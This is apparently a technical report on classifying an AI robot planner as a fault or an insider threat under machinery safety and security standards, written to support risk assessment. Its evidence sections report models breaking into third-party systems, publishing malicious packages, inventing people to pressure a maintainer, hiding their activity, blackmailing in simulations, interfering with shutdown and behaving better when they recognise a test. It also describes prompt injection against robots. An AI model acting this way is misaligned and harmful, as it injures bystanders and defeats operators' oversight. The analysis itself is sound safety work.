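# Treating an AI planner as a possible insider attacker: IEC 62443, IEC TS 63074, ISO 10218 and the EU Machinery Regulation

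## Background: AI planners, safety controllers and the rules that apply

An industrial robot is a reprogrammable machine, usually a jointed arm, that moves along three or more axes and does factory work such as welding, packing or loading other machines. For most of the history of industrial robots, engineers programmed every movement in advance. According to *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a short guide from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the Unimate arm that General Motors put to work in a die-casting plant in the 1960s followed step-by-step commands stored in its memory. Most robots still run stored programs, but some now take their tasks from an AI planner, a model that turns a goal into commands for the robot. The planner is usually a language model or a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text.

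A planner makes a machine harder to assess because it can go wrong in ways that resemble either an attack or a fault. Factory security standards deal with hostile people and malicious software, while factory safety standards deal with faults such as a dead sensor or a programming mistake. A faulty planner makes errors that serve no aim. A hijacked planner acts on an outsider's input or tampering, for instance through prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions contained in text or an image that it was meant to read as data. A misaligned planner pursues an aim that its operators did not give it. Misalignment is the hardest to classify because it involves neither a malfunction nor an outside attacker.

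### How a command reaches the arm

Suppose a factory needs ten castings moved from a crate to a washing tray. The planner receives this goal as a sentence or as a record from the factory's scheduling software. It combines the goal with a camera image and produces a sequence of instructions: open the gripper, go to these coordinates, close the gripper, lift. The robot controller, the computer that comes with the arm, turns each instruction into a path and calculates the angle of every joint along it. It then keeps sending updated targets to the drives, which feed current to the motors. Sensors in the joints report the actual position, and the controller corrects any difference. This loop runs on a scale of milliseconds, and the planner, which works on a scale of seconds, takes no part in it.

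A robot controller carries out any well-formed command that the arm can physically perform, with no check on whether the move is harmful. Protecting people therefore depends on a second chain of equipment. A safety controller, either a separate computer or a separately engineered part of the robot controller, reads devices such as laser scanners, door switches and emergency-stop buttons. When a scanner detects someone too close, the safety controller stops the motion or holds the speed under a limit, whatever command the planner has sent.

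This arrangement is the cell's best protection, but it has gaps. The safety controller responds only to conditions that its designers foresaw. A person inside the scanner's field triggers a stop, but a heavy casting released at the wrong moment, at a permitted speed, does not. The field size and speed limit are also software settings that somebody must be able to change. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), usually cited as IEC TS 63074, names the re-programming of machine functions, "including safety", as one reason industrial systems are open to attack.

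### Terms from safety and from security

A safety function is a machine function whose failure can immediately raise the risk of injury. The standard example is the protective stop, which a safety device triggers when a person comes too near. The safety-related control system (SCS) is the part of the machine's control system that carries out its safety functions. Here it consists of the scanner, the safety controller and the circuit that halts the drives.

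Engineers grade how reliably a safety function must work on one of two scales. The performance level (PL) comes from the standard ISO 13849-1 and runs from a to e. The safety integrity level (SIL) comes from IEC 62061 for machinery and runs from 1 to 3. Each grade corresponds to a band for the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour, usually written PFH. For PL d, and equally for SIL 2, the band is

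10⁻⁷ ≤ PFH < 10⁻⁶

The upper end of that range is one dangerous failure per million hours, or about 114 years of continuous operation. The scales also set rules for design and software development, because calculations based on component wear don't account for programming mistakes. The kind of planner considered here has neither rating, and nobody relies on it, at least on paper, to keep people from injury.

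Security engineers start by identifying threat sources, which are the people, groups or things that threats come from (some documents call them "threat agents"). An insider is a threat source that already has legitimate access and privileges. A disgruntled technician with a valid password is an insider, but a stranger who has stolen that password is not, even though their log entries may look the same.

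### The one document that is law

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, the Machinery Regulation, is an EU law that replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive and applies from 20 January 2027. It binds whoever places machinery on the EU market, mainly the manufacturer. A company that assembles a robot arm, a gripper and a scanner into a working cell is normally the manufacturer of the whole cell. RISE's *Webinar*, a notice from the Swedish research institute, lists cybersecurity and AI-enabled functions among the areas where the requirements become stricter. Annex III contains the essential health and safety requirements, including protection against corruption, the Regulation's word for accidental or intentional interference with software, data or signals on which safety depends.

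Everything else in the assessment is voluntary, though some of it has legal effects. Product Compliance Institute's *EU* (2025) explains that European standards bodies write a harmonised standard, the Official Journal of the EU publishes its reference, and a manufacturer who follows the standard then gains a "presumption of conformity" with the essential requirements. A manufacturer may take another route but must then show compliance without this presumption. In its draft request for machinery standards, the European Commission limits the presumption to the requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof". If no clause of a standard deals with a planner that works against its operators, following the standard creates no presumption on that point.

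### The voluntary standards

IEC 62443 is the main family of security standards for industrial automation. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes it and develops it with the International Society of Automation. Companies have to follow it only where a contract or a national rule requires it. Its parts follow the division of labour in a plant. *Cybersecurity involves process, people, and technology*, a chapter from a German handbook published by VDE Verlag, sets this out by role. The asset owner, who is accountable for the plant, follows part 2-1. Integrators, who design and commission the system, and maintenance firms follow part 2-4. Part 3-2 covers risk assessment, and part 3-3 covers security requirements for whole systems, including robot controls. Parts 4-1 and 4-2 address product suppliers. One company may hold several roles. Part 3-3, the technical core, dates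 from 2013, and a second edition was still in preparation in 2025.

Part 3-3 groups its requirements under seven headings, the foundational requirements (FRs). Niemann (2025), in *IEC 62443 from the planner's and operator's point of view*, gives the list (his "planner" is a human engineer, the system integrator):

1. Identification and authentication control: establish who or what is connecting.
2. Use control: limit what an authenticated user, device or program may do.
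3. System integrity: prevent unauthorised changes to software, data and messages.
4. Data confidentiality: keep information from those who should not have it.
5. Restricted data flow: divide the network and control what crosses the divisions.
6. Timely response to events: record and report violations, and act on them.
7. Resource availability: keep essential functions running, even under attack.

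Each heading contains numbered system requirements (SRs), some with requirement enhancements (REs) that apply at higher security levels. Security levels run from 1 to 4 according to the kind of attacker to be withstood. A level can be a target (SL-T), the level a product is capable of (SL-C) or the level the finished system achieves (SL-A). A zone is a group of assets with the same security requirements. A conduit is the set of communication paths between zones and has its own security requirements.

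IEC TS 63074:2023 connects the IEC 62443 security series to machine safety. IEC's technical committee 44, which handles the electrical side of machine safety, wrote it for designers and integrators of safety-related control systems. It selects the parts of IEC 62443 relevant to these systems. It does not cover attacks that affect only output or quality, or physical tampering such as rewiring. As a technical specification, it ranks below a full standard. CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, reproduces the text unchanged in its European edition, *Safety of machinery* (2024), and allows its national members to keep conflicting standards in force.

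ISO 10218 is the safety standard for industrial robots. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised both parts in 2025, and its robotics committee, ISO/TC 299, wrote them with a European counterpart. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), is for robot manufacturers and treats the arm as partly completed machinery. Part 2 is mainly for integrators (ISO, 2025) and covers the finished application and the cell around it. Countries adopt the standard in their own editions. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) describes work to bring the new text into R15.06 in the United States and Z434 in Canada. Both parts now contain cybersecurity requirements, which the 2011 editions lacked.

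Part 2 defines a "robot" to include the means of programming it, with any communications interface, and a "robot application" to include the task program. A planner that writes or replaces the task program therefore supplies part of what the integrator has to make safe, even though the definitions do not mention AI.

EN 50742, the newest of the set, was still unfinished in autumn 2026. CENELEC's committee 44X is writing it at the Commission's request, to give manufacturers a way to meet the Regulation's requirements on protection against corruption. The final draft was out for its last vote in early October 2026, according to *Planned standard for protection against corruption*, a running account by the consultancy IBF Solutions. The public draft of December 2025, CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), offers approach A for manufacturers who do not use IEC 62443 and approach B for those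 who do. Approach A assigns each safety function a safety-related security level (SRSL) from 0 to 3, according to the attack it must withstand. The draft covers a machine's interfaces to outside services but not the services themselves or the role of the user. Details may have changed since that draft.

The draft also separates security from the failure rates behind PL and SIL. CENELEC states that the probability of someone exploiting a vulnerability "cannot be predicted", so an assessor can judge the risk only by its impact on functional safety. IEC TS 63074, however, defines security risk as a probability, a definition it takes from IEC 62443. The two documents therefore give conflicting guidance to anyone who wants to enter a misaligned planner as a number in a risk table.

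### The example cell

The following cell is invented, and so are its settings. A company that makes pumps wants a robot to move castings from crates into washing trays, and its integrator will hand over the finished cell in March 2027, after the Machinery Regulation has begun to apply. An operator walks in several times a shift to change the crates. The cell has these components:

- a six-axis arm with a gripper, its drives and its robot controller;
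- a safety controller with a laser scanner that watches the floor. If a person enters the outer field, the safety controller holds the arm to 250 mm per second; if a person enters the inner field, it triggers a protective stop;
- an edge computer, a small industrial PC beside the cell, running the planner software. For the harder reasoning this software calls a model in its vendor's cloud, and the two together make up the planner;
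- a camera above the crates, which has no safety role;
- the factory's production system, which issues work orders. Each order has a notes field where sales staff and customers can write freely;
- a remote maintenance link, through which the integrator's technicians reach the cell from their own office.

| Data flow | From | To | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work orders | Production system | Edge computer | Part numbers, quantities, free-text notes |
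| Camera images | Camera | Edge computer | Pictures of crates, labels and trays |
| Cloud link | Edge computer | Vendor's cloud model, and back | Goals and images out, plans in |
| Motion commands | Edge computer | Robot controller | Target positions, speeds, gripper actions |
| Status reports | Robot controller | Edge computer | Positions, errors, stops |
| Drive signals | Robot controller | Drives, and back | Joint targets out, measured positions in |
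| Scanner signal | Laser scanner | Safety controller | Whether a person is in either field |
| Safety outputs | Safety controller | Drives and robot controller | Protective stop, speed limit |
| Remote maintenance | Integrator's office | Edge computer, robot controller, safety controller | Updates, diagnosis, changes to settings |

In the first design, one network switch connects the edge computer, the robot controller and the port technicians use to configure the safety controller. The planner has an account on the robot controller but not on the safety controller. Its network traffic can reach both.

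The cloud link is a security concern even without misalignment. *Information security aspects of Industrial Control Systems* (Flå, Törn and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes plants that only send data to a cloud service from plants that the service can influence. In the first group, the main exposure is the data. In the second, attackers can target the input interface and every cloud service that processes the input. The paper's example is the stoppage of Danish trains in the autumn of 2022, after an attack on a company that ran the back end of an app the drivers needed.

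### The question for the assessment

The planner has a genuine account, the network is set up for its traffic, and the robot controller executes its commands, so an assessor who checks this cell for intruders will find nothing wrong with it. If the planner began to act against the people who run the cell, it could do a fair amount of damage without breaking in.

Some of the wording in these documents could cover such a component. TS 63074 describes threats as "internal or external", and its definition of a cyber threat includes any circumstance, event or action that could do damage, and does not require a person to be behind it. Niemann includes the actions of authorised users among the threats that a risk analysis should cover. But TS 63074 focuses on intentional malicious actions, and it defines an attack as an "assault on a system that derives from an intelligent threat". That definition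 goes back to IEC 62443-3-3 in 2013, when no committee had a reason to ask whether part of a control system could be an intelligent threat or have intentions.

The question is whether rules built for outside attackers and for faults can describe a capable component that already has permission to command the machine. The answer matters because an assessor who treats the planner as a source of faults will look for its error rate and the safety function that catches its errors, while one who treats it as a threat will check what its account can reach. In the first design of this cell, the planner's traffic reaches the port where technicians set the size of the scanner's fields.

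## What evidence there is that a planner could act against its operators

An assessor who lists the planner as a threat source will have to defend that entry to a customer who bought the robot to move castings. The evidence has to show what a model did, with what access and how often, and whether any of it carries over to a planner running on a small computer beside a robot arm. Researchers have collected evidence on real robots of planners making mistakes and of outsiders steering them. But nearly all the evidence of planners going against their operators unprompted comes from software agents, which are language models that work through a computer on their own over many steps.

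### Planners that make mistakes

Nobody seriously disputes that planners make mistakes. In *Butter-Bench* (2025), the company Andon Labs had language models control a robot vacuum cleaner and tested them on the parts of a simple errand, bringing someone the butter. The best model scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. Much stronger models have come out since, so the 40% is out of date, but an assessor can include a faulty planner in a risk assessment without an exact figure.

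A model's mistake can also lead to behaviour that looks much less like a fault. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases in which its models got into strangers' computers during tests. In one case, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was tasked with breaking into a practice machine. It accidentally gave that machine a network address that clashed with another one, which made the target unreachable and the task impossible. The model tried to abort, but the command failed because of an error in the test software, and it tried to give up seven more times. Between these attempts it explored, found a machine that belonged to an unrelated third party, used a password stored there to gain administrator access, and read one person's private information. A fault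 analysis of that run would list the address conflict and the broken abort command, but neither explains why the model broke into the third party's machine.

### Planners that an outsider steers

RoboPAIR, published in 2024, is an automated method for getting robots controlled by language models to accept harmful instructions. Robey and colleagues tested it on a simulated self-driving system, a wheeled robot and a commercial robot dog, and in many of their tests it succeeded every time. But the attacker in those tests could give the robot instructions directly. In the example cell, the more likely attacker can't do that and can only place text or images where the planner will read them.

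Later experiments came closer to that case. *CHAI* (Burbano et al., 2025) put signs with misleading instructions in view of vision-language models that were steering drones and cars. The attack worked in up to 95.5% of attempts when the model was tracking an object from the air, and less often when it was driving or landing. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang et al., 2025) tested models that convert images and a sentence directly into robot arm movements. In simulation, a small coloured patch in the camera's view cut the share of completed tasks by up to 100%.

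These percentages measure different things. A patch that makes an arm miss the crate reduces the factory's output, but a sign that makes a vehicle follow the wrong target gives the attacker some control over where the machine goes, which is much worse for anyone standing nearby. Wang and colleagues could also inspect the internals of their open model, whereas an outsider trying to mislead the cell's cloud model would have less information. Still, outsiders can reach the planner through crate labels and order notes, so the assessor can list the hijacked planner based on robot experiments alone.

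The outsider could also be another AI agent. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity exercise in which one agent left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the messages included instructions for reusing accounts that the agent had left behind, and later agents found and used them. Those later agents acted on text they came across in their work, without anyone having broken into them, and the planner will do roughly the same with every work order.

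### The simulated cases of 2025

*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, is the usual starting point for misaligned planners, and it describes its result as an insider threat. The researchers gave sixteen models from several developers access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs.

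The scenario was contrived, as its designers acknowledged, and left the model few other ways to avoid replacement. In a more informative variant, the researchers had Claude Opus 4 consider whether the situation was real. It resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. A model may therefore look safer than it is if it recognises that it is being tested.

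In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic mentions substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but it is hard for outsiders to tell how much of that progress is real. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company says it withheld the full results of its scenarios for a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, because the model so often remarked that it was in a test.

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported in 2026 that a language model controlling a robot dog sometimes interfered with its own shutdown.

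### The incidents of 2026

The cases from 2026 are stronger evidence because the victims were real. Anthropic's four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Seven runs, each with between 10 and 34 hours of active work, led to intrusions. Anthropic then ran a deliberately broad search of about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity. This is some evidence that such incidents are rare, although most of those models presumably never had the opportunity to break into a real system.

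The worst of the four involved Claude Mythos 5. The model published a malicious package in the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and 15 systems installed it. It then used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic tested that explanation by rerunning the model from points midway through the transcript, with altered evidence about whether the systems were real. When the evidence that they were real was clearer, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

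In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It had identified the company as real but treated the attack as permitted. In unchanged reruns, it acted against the company's systems about 69% of the time. A notice on the system that access was not permitted cut this to about 23%, and most of those cases involved only reading. An explicit message from the operator cut it to zero.

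The other large case comes from a UK AISI exercise, in which staff ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35. In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it, but he refused. It also tried to make its earlier activity look harmless during that sequence. In Anthropic's own Mythos 5 incident, one type of monitor would have missed the problem.

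Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the UK AISI incident in a simulation. A model on a long task periodically writes itself a summary of its work so far, and the researchers edited that summary just before the attack. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When questioned separately, Mythos 5 mostly agreed that an attack would harm someone and was out of bounds, but when it continued the task, it attacked in every observed sample. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

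This finding may be especially useful to the assessor. An integrator might propose to control the planner with a sentence in its instructions, such as "never change safety settings", and test this by asking the planner whether it would change them. Opus 4.7 obeyed the operator's message every time, but the Mythos 5 results show that both the instruction and the test can fail.

### How much the rates depend on the model and the test

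Both organisations then built simulated exercises and ran several models through them. Järviniemi and colleagues used 100 scenarios and counted attempts to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Anthropic used 150 runs and counted any severely harmful action, which also included faking an identity or deceiving a person.

| Model | Attempted to deliver malicious code (Järviniemi and colleagues) | Took a severely harmful action (Anthropic) |
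|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

In the UK AISI scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 32% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7%, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never went that far.

Both exercises put Mythos 5 far ahead of the other models but agree on little else. Opus 5 looks almost harmless in one column and alarming in the other, partly because the teams counted different things. Anthropic also warns that its rates are probably inflated, since the software running the scenarios is designed to provoke bad behaviour. The percentages in this table are not suitable for use in a risk assessment for a robot cell.

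The low figures for newer models also need care. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the newer Claude models suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested, so the researchers could not tell whether the models had improved or had only become better at recognising the test. When the models stopped short of the attack, Opus 5 mostly reasoned that it was out of scope or harmful, while GPT-5.5, which scored zero, mostly cited practical obstacles that a later model might be able to get round.

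### The motive

The incidents of 2026 only partly fit the strict definition of misalignment. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task in its four cases, and UK AISI concluded that the agents acted as they did to solve the challenge. But nobody had asked for the intermediate steps, such as the malicious package and the invented people. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) still treats this as an alignment failure, because it defines alignment to include respecting the limits a model has been given. That reading would be a sensible one for an assessor to adopt, because it made no difference to the maintainer whether the agent was pursuing its own goal or taking someone else's too far.

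It also makes the threat easier to imagine in a pump factory, where a planner could act against its operators in pursuit of an ordinary production goal. Suppose the schedule calls for a full tray every four minutes, and the operator's visits keep slowing the arm to 250 mm per second. A smaller scanner field would bring the cell back on schedule, and the planner can reach that setting over the network. This is conjecture, because the agents in the incidents were ordered to break into something, unlike a planner ordered to move castings.

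### The objection that the tests were artificial

That difference is the best reason to doubt that any of this belongs in a machinery assessment. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. The models ran without the safeguards that normally block attacks, and Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. UK AISI sees no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. Some of its prompts contained an error that made the challenge look unsolvable by permitted means, which is likely to push a model towards forbidden ones.

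There is evidence of good behaviour too. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working in an insider's position, as coding assistants inside an AI company. It found no confirmed case of sabotage. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that the models of summer 2025 would contribute to a catastrophe through misaligned action at "very low, but not fully negligible".

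Misconfiguration explains less than it first appears to. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that the testers in the UK AISI tests had deliberately provided the internet connection. Some of the agents that overstepped had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. When Anthropic first disclosed its own cases, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it regarded them as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. But by September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer outputs without the task history were much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system.

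Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder episodes that involved no order to attack, some of them on websites of US government agencies. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone, and worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token. The company judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company nonetheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. For the cell, a planner that works around a restriction to finish a tray is a more plausible worry than one that sets out to attack the factory.

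The reassuring sabotage tests have the same weakness as the blackmail tests. In a later round, UK AISI again cautioned that models may behave differently when they recognise an evaluation, and that it had tested only a limited number of scenarios. In that round, Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage at roughly twice the rate of Opus 4.6.

The objection does rule out estimating how likely the planner is to act against its operators, but it doesn't justify leaving the planner off the list. Security assessments are supposed to allow for wrongly configured equipment, such as the shared switch in the cell's first design. Two of the best-resourced testing teams in the world left a path open to a capable model, one by mistake and the other because it had not reconsidered an old decision. A firm that installs robot cells for pump makers could do the same.

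### A capability profile for the planner

Threat assessments describe a threat source by its capabilities, resources and possible motives. AI developers have begun to describe their own models in similar terms. In a 2026 risk report, Anthropic considers a model that uses its access within an organisation to exploit, manipulate or tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, which is close to a textbook description of an insider.

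The entries below are for the example cell and assume that the vendor's cloud runs a frontier model.

| Attribute | Entry for the planner | Shown on robots | Shown for software agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | Uneven at physical tasks, expert with computers | Planning and carrying out errands, with many errors | Breaking into real systems, writing malicious code, deceiving people |
| Resources | The vendor's computing power, and any programs it can run on the edge computer | Direct command of the machine | Opening accounts, using credentials found on the way |
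| Access | An account on the robot controller, and a network path to the safety controller | Harmful commands sent through the normal control channel | Use of connections that the operators had overlooked or left open |
| Knowledge of the plant | Work orders, camera images, positions, errors and stops | Reading scenes and signs, including misleading ones | Researching unfamiliar systems and the people who run them |
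| Persistence | One work order, or longer if the software keeps a memory | Short tasks | 10 to 34 hours of continuous work |
| Motive | Finishing the assigned task | Interference with shutdown in some trials | Forbidden steps towards an assigned task |

The entry for skills may understate the evidence that applies to factories. Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* relays a UK AISI finding that Claude Mythos was the first frontier model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system. The report is second-hand and the attack was simulated, but the finding suggests that industrial equipment is not too obscure for these models.

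The software evidence is most likely to fail to transfer to a planner because of differences in resources. Every agent in the 2026 incidents could run commands on a computer. If the planner software accepts only target positions, speeds and gripper actions from the cloud model, the model can misuse the arm but has no obvious way to write to the safety controller's port, however skilled it is. If the software also lets the model run scripts on the edge computer, perhaps to diagnose its own errors, most of the right-hand column becomes relevant. The integrator can find out what the software allows by asking the vendor, and should do so before arguing about motives.

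How long a planner can pursue a plan also depends on its design. A model that starts afresh with each work order can't pursue one for 34 hours unless it can read what was written in earlier sessions. Agents in the UK AISI exercise continued an earlier agent's work by reading its messages, and a log or notes file that the planner both writes and reads could serve the same purpose.

The planner seems weakest in its knowledge of the plant, since it receives no drawings, no safety settings and no account of who works where. But it does receive a report each time the arm stops. If something in the system keeps those reports, a few weeks of them would show fairly well when the operator comes in.

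The profile holds for only one version of one model. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 are one version step apart, but their rates in the UK AISI scenarios were 60% and 0.3%. The vendor may be able to replace its cloud model overnight without anyone touching the machine. The assessor can name the version in the assessment and require notice of any change, or fill in the table for the worst model the vendor might plausibly supply.

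## Deciding whether planner misbehaviour is a fault or a threat

A robot cell usually has two risk files, a safety assessment under the machine-safety standards and a security assessment under IEC 62443, and the assessor has to decide which one the planner belongs in. IEC TS 63074 notes that the people qualified to build security measures are not necessarily qualified to build safety-related control systems. If each group assumes a hazard is the other's job, the hazard can be left out of both files.

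Two hazards from the example cell show the difficulty. In the first, the planner reaches the safety controller over the shared switch and shrinks the scanner's inner field. In the second, it drops a casting by opening the gripper above an operator who is changing crates. The planner needs only the access the integrator gave it to drop the casting.

### The available definitions

IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety functions that depend on electronics and software. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report usually cited as ISO/IEC TR 5469, repeats IEC 61508's definition of a systematic failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause" that can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or something similar. If a programmer types 2,500 instead of 250 as a speed limit, the mistake has the same effect every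 time, and a new controller with the same software will repeat it.

In TS 63074, IEC defines a threat as a circumstance or event that could harm operations, assets, control systems or people "via unauthorized access, destruction, disclosure, modification of data and/or denial of service". An attack must also come from an intelligent threat. IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), usually cited as IEC TR 63069, is a guide to using IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together. It reprints a fuller definition from 2009, which describes an attack as a deliberate attempt to evade security services and violate a system's security policy. In an inside attack, an authorised "entity", which does not have to be a person, uses its access in a way "not approved by those who granted the authorization".

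The last definition comes from the car industry. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that ISO 26262 covers systematic faults and random hardware faults in vehicles, while ISO 21448 adds functional insufficiencies, which matter most for systems with complex sensors. For example, a camera system may miss a pedestrian in low sun because its performance isn't good enough for that situation, even though it has no broken part or programming mistake. ISO 21448 does not apply to factory robots, but TR 5469 refers to it, and the idea of functional insufficiency suits AI planners well.

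| Category | Faulty planner | Hijacked planner | Misaligned planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic failure (IEC 61508) | Fits loosely, since the same request can produce different plans | Fits the weakness that let the outsider in | Fits only if training counts as design |
| Threat (IEC TS 63074) | Fits if the error alters data or blocks a service | Fits | Fits the scanner change, but not clearly the dropped casting |
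| Attack (IEC TS 63074 and TR 63069) | Does not fit | Fits, with the outsider as the intelligent threat | Depends on whether the planner's act counts as deliberate |
| Functional insufficiency (ISO 21448) | Fits best | Fits poor resistance to misleading input | Fits badly, since the planner may perform very well |

Even the faulty planner does not fit the safety terms exactly. Under the definition TS 63074 takes from IEC 61508, a dangerous failure can only happen in something that helps to carry out a safety function. The planner doesn't, so its errors are hazards that the safety functions have to control, and they do not belong in a PFH calculation.

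A misaligned planner that drops the casting falls outside almost all of these definitions. The gripper, the robot controller and the scanner all work as designed. Nobody gains unauthorised access, no data change, and the planner may perform excellently by its own measure. Only the 2009 description of an inside attack comes close to covering the case, and it depends on somebody having decided which uses of the account are approved. The integrator can write those uses into the cell's security policy. If the policy allows the planner to open the gripper only above a crate or a tray, opening it above a person is an unapproved use, although whether the act was deliberate remains an open question.

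### Guidance that joins safety and security

IEC 61508 requires safety engineers to consider hostile acts. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, a critical review, reproduces the relevant clauses. The hazard analysis must cover all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including faults, foreseeable misuse and "malevolent or unauthorised action". It must cover the equipment's control system as well as the equipment, so it includes a planner that has no safety rating. The assessor can enter the scanner change as an unauthorised action without proving malice, because the clause covers either kind of action.

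The resulting obligations are weak. If the analysis finds such an action reasonably foreseeable, a security threats analysis "should" follow, which in a standard is only a recommendation. The review's criticism is that IEC 61508 calls for analyses and documentation but no specific protection. What counts as "reasonably foreseeable" is also open to argument. The incidents of 2026 make it hard to call unauthorised action unforeseeable when a planner can run scripts on the edge computer. The case for foreseeability is weaker when the planner can only send motion commands, but the hazard analysis has to consider wrong commands from that planner anyway.

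The draft of part 1 of the third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), was open for voting from February to May 2025. It clarifies the standard's position on AI and security but confines its security requirements to the hazard and risk analysis. The catalogue lists it as unpublished, with a forecast date of 7 September 2026. Before the cell's handover in March 2027, the assessor should check whether it has been published and, if not, cite the 2010 edition.

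TR 63069 treats safety and security as separate disciplines. It defines a domain for each by the standard that people work to, and has separate clauses for foreseeable misuse, under safety, and for preventing malevolent and unauthorised actions, under security. It also defines a "security environment" as an area in which all relevant security measures are in place and effective. This concept can mislead a safety engineer working on this cell, because assuming a secure environment around the cell establishes nothing about the planner, which is already inside it. The more useful part of the report places both risk assessments under a common higher-level assessment, where a hazard could have a single entry that both teams must address.

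The assessor should check the status of TR 63069 before citing it. IEC (2019) lists the report in its catalogue as a first edition with a stability date of 2026, when the committee is to confirm, amend, replace or withdraw it. A successor that will contain requirements has been in preparation since April 2025, according to DIN's German project entry, *Framework for safety and security*. IEC's *Lifecycle requirements for functional safety and security for IACS* (2020) was an earlier attempt to give safety and security a joint lifecycle, and IEC withdrew it in January 2025. Some safety documents contain no security requirements. One example is OPC Foundation's *Security policy*, a clause in a specification for safety communication, which calls for a separate IEC 62443 analysis of the finished application.

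TR 5469 starts from the AI instead. ISO/IEC sort uses of AI by how close they come to a safety function:

- Level A covers AI inside the safety-related system.
- Level B covers AI that engineers use only while developing it.
- Level C covers AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the machine calls on the function.
- Level D covers AI that has no effect on the safety function because of sufficient segregation and control of its behaviour.

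The planner's vendor will probably want to claim level D. That claim fails in the first design of the cell because the planner's traffic reaches the port for the safety settings. Even if the planner couldn't reach that port, it would still decide where the arm goes, and therefore how often the arm triggers some of the safety functions. TR 5469 gives this as an example of level C. It also covers malicious inputs, and therefore the hijacked planner, but none of its headings on AI risk factors concerns a system that pursues an aim of its own.

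Specialists in AI and functional safety are jointly writing the successor to TR 5469, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It is to contain requirements as well as advice. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German entry for part 1, that part covers the use of non-AI safety functions to protect a system that uses AI, as in the example cell. Part 3 will contain worked examples and, according to BSI, the British standards body, general considerations on how security threats can affect an AI system's safety. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, the project entry for part 3, shows a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026, so the assessor can't yet rely on that part.

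The new IEC 61508 will rely on that series. Under the draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the standard applies directly to software of technology class I, which developers can handle with existing safety methods. It applies to class II software only together with TS 22440, and it doesn't cover class III software. These classes matter for AI that performs a safety function, but the usage level matters more for a planner outside the safety functions.

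### The case for calling it a fault

A planner has no legal standing and, as far as anyone knows, no moral responsibility, while the company that chose it and connected it to a robot has both. If the manufacturer can describe a bad plan as an attack, it may start to treat a defective component as somebody else's crime. Calling the behaviour a fault keeps the duty to correct it with the manufacturer. It also gives the assessor an established process to follow. The usual fix for a systematic failure is to change the design, which is roughly what a vendor does when it retrains or replaces a model.

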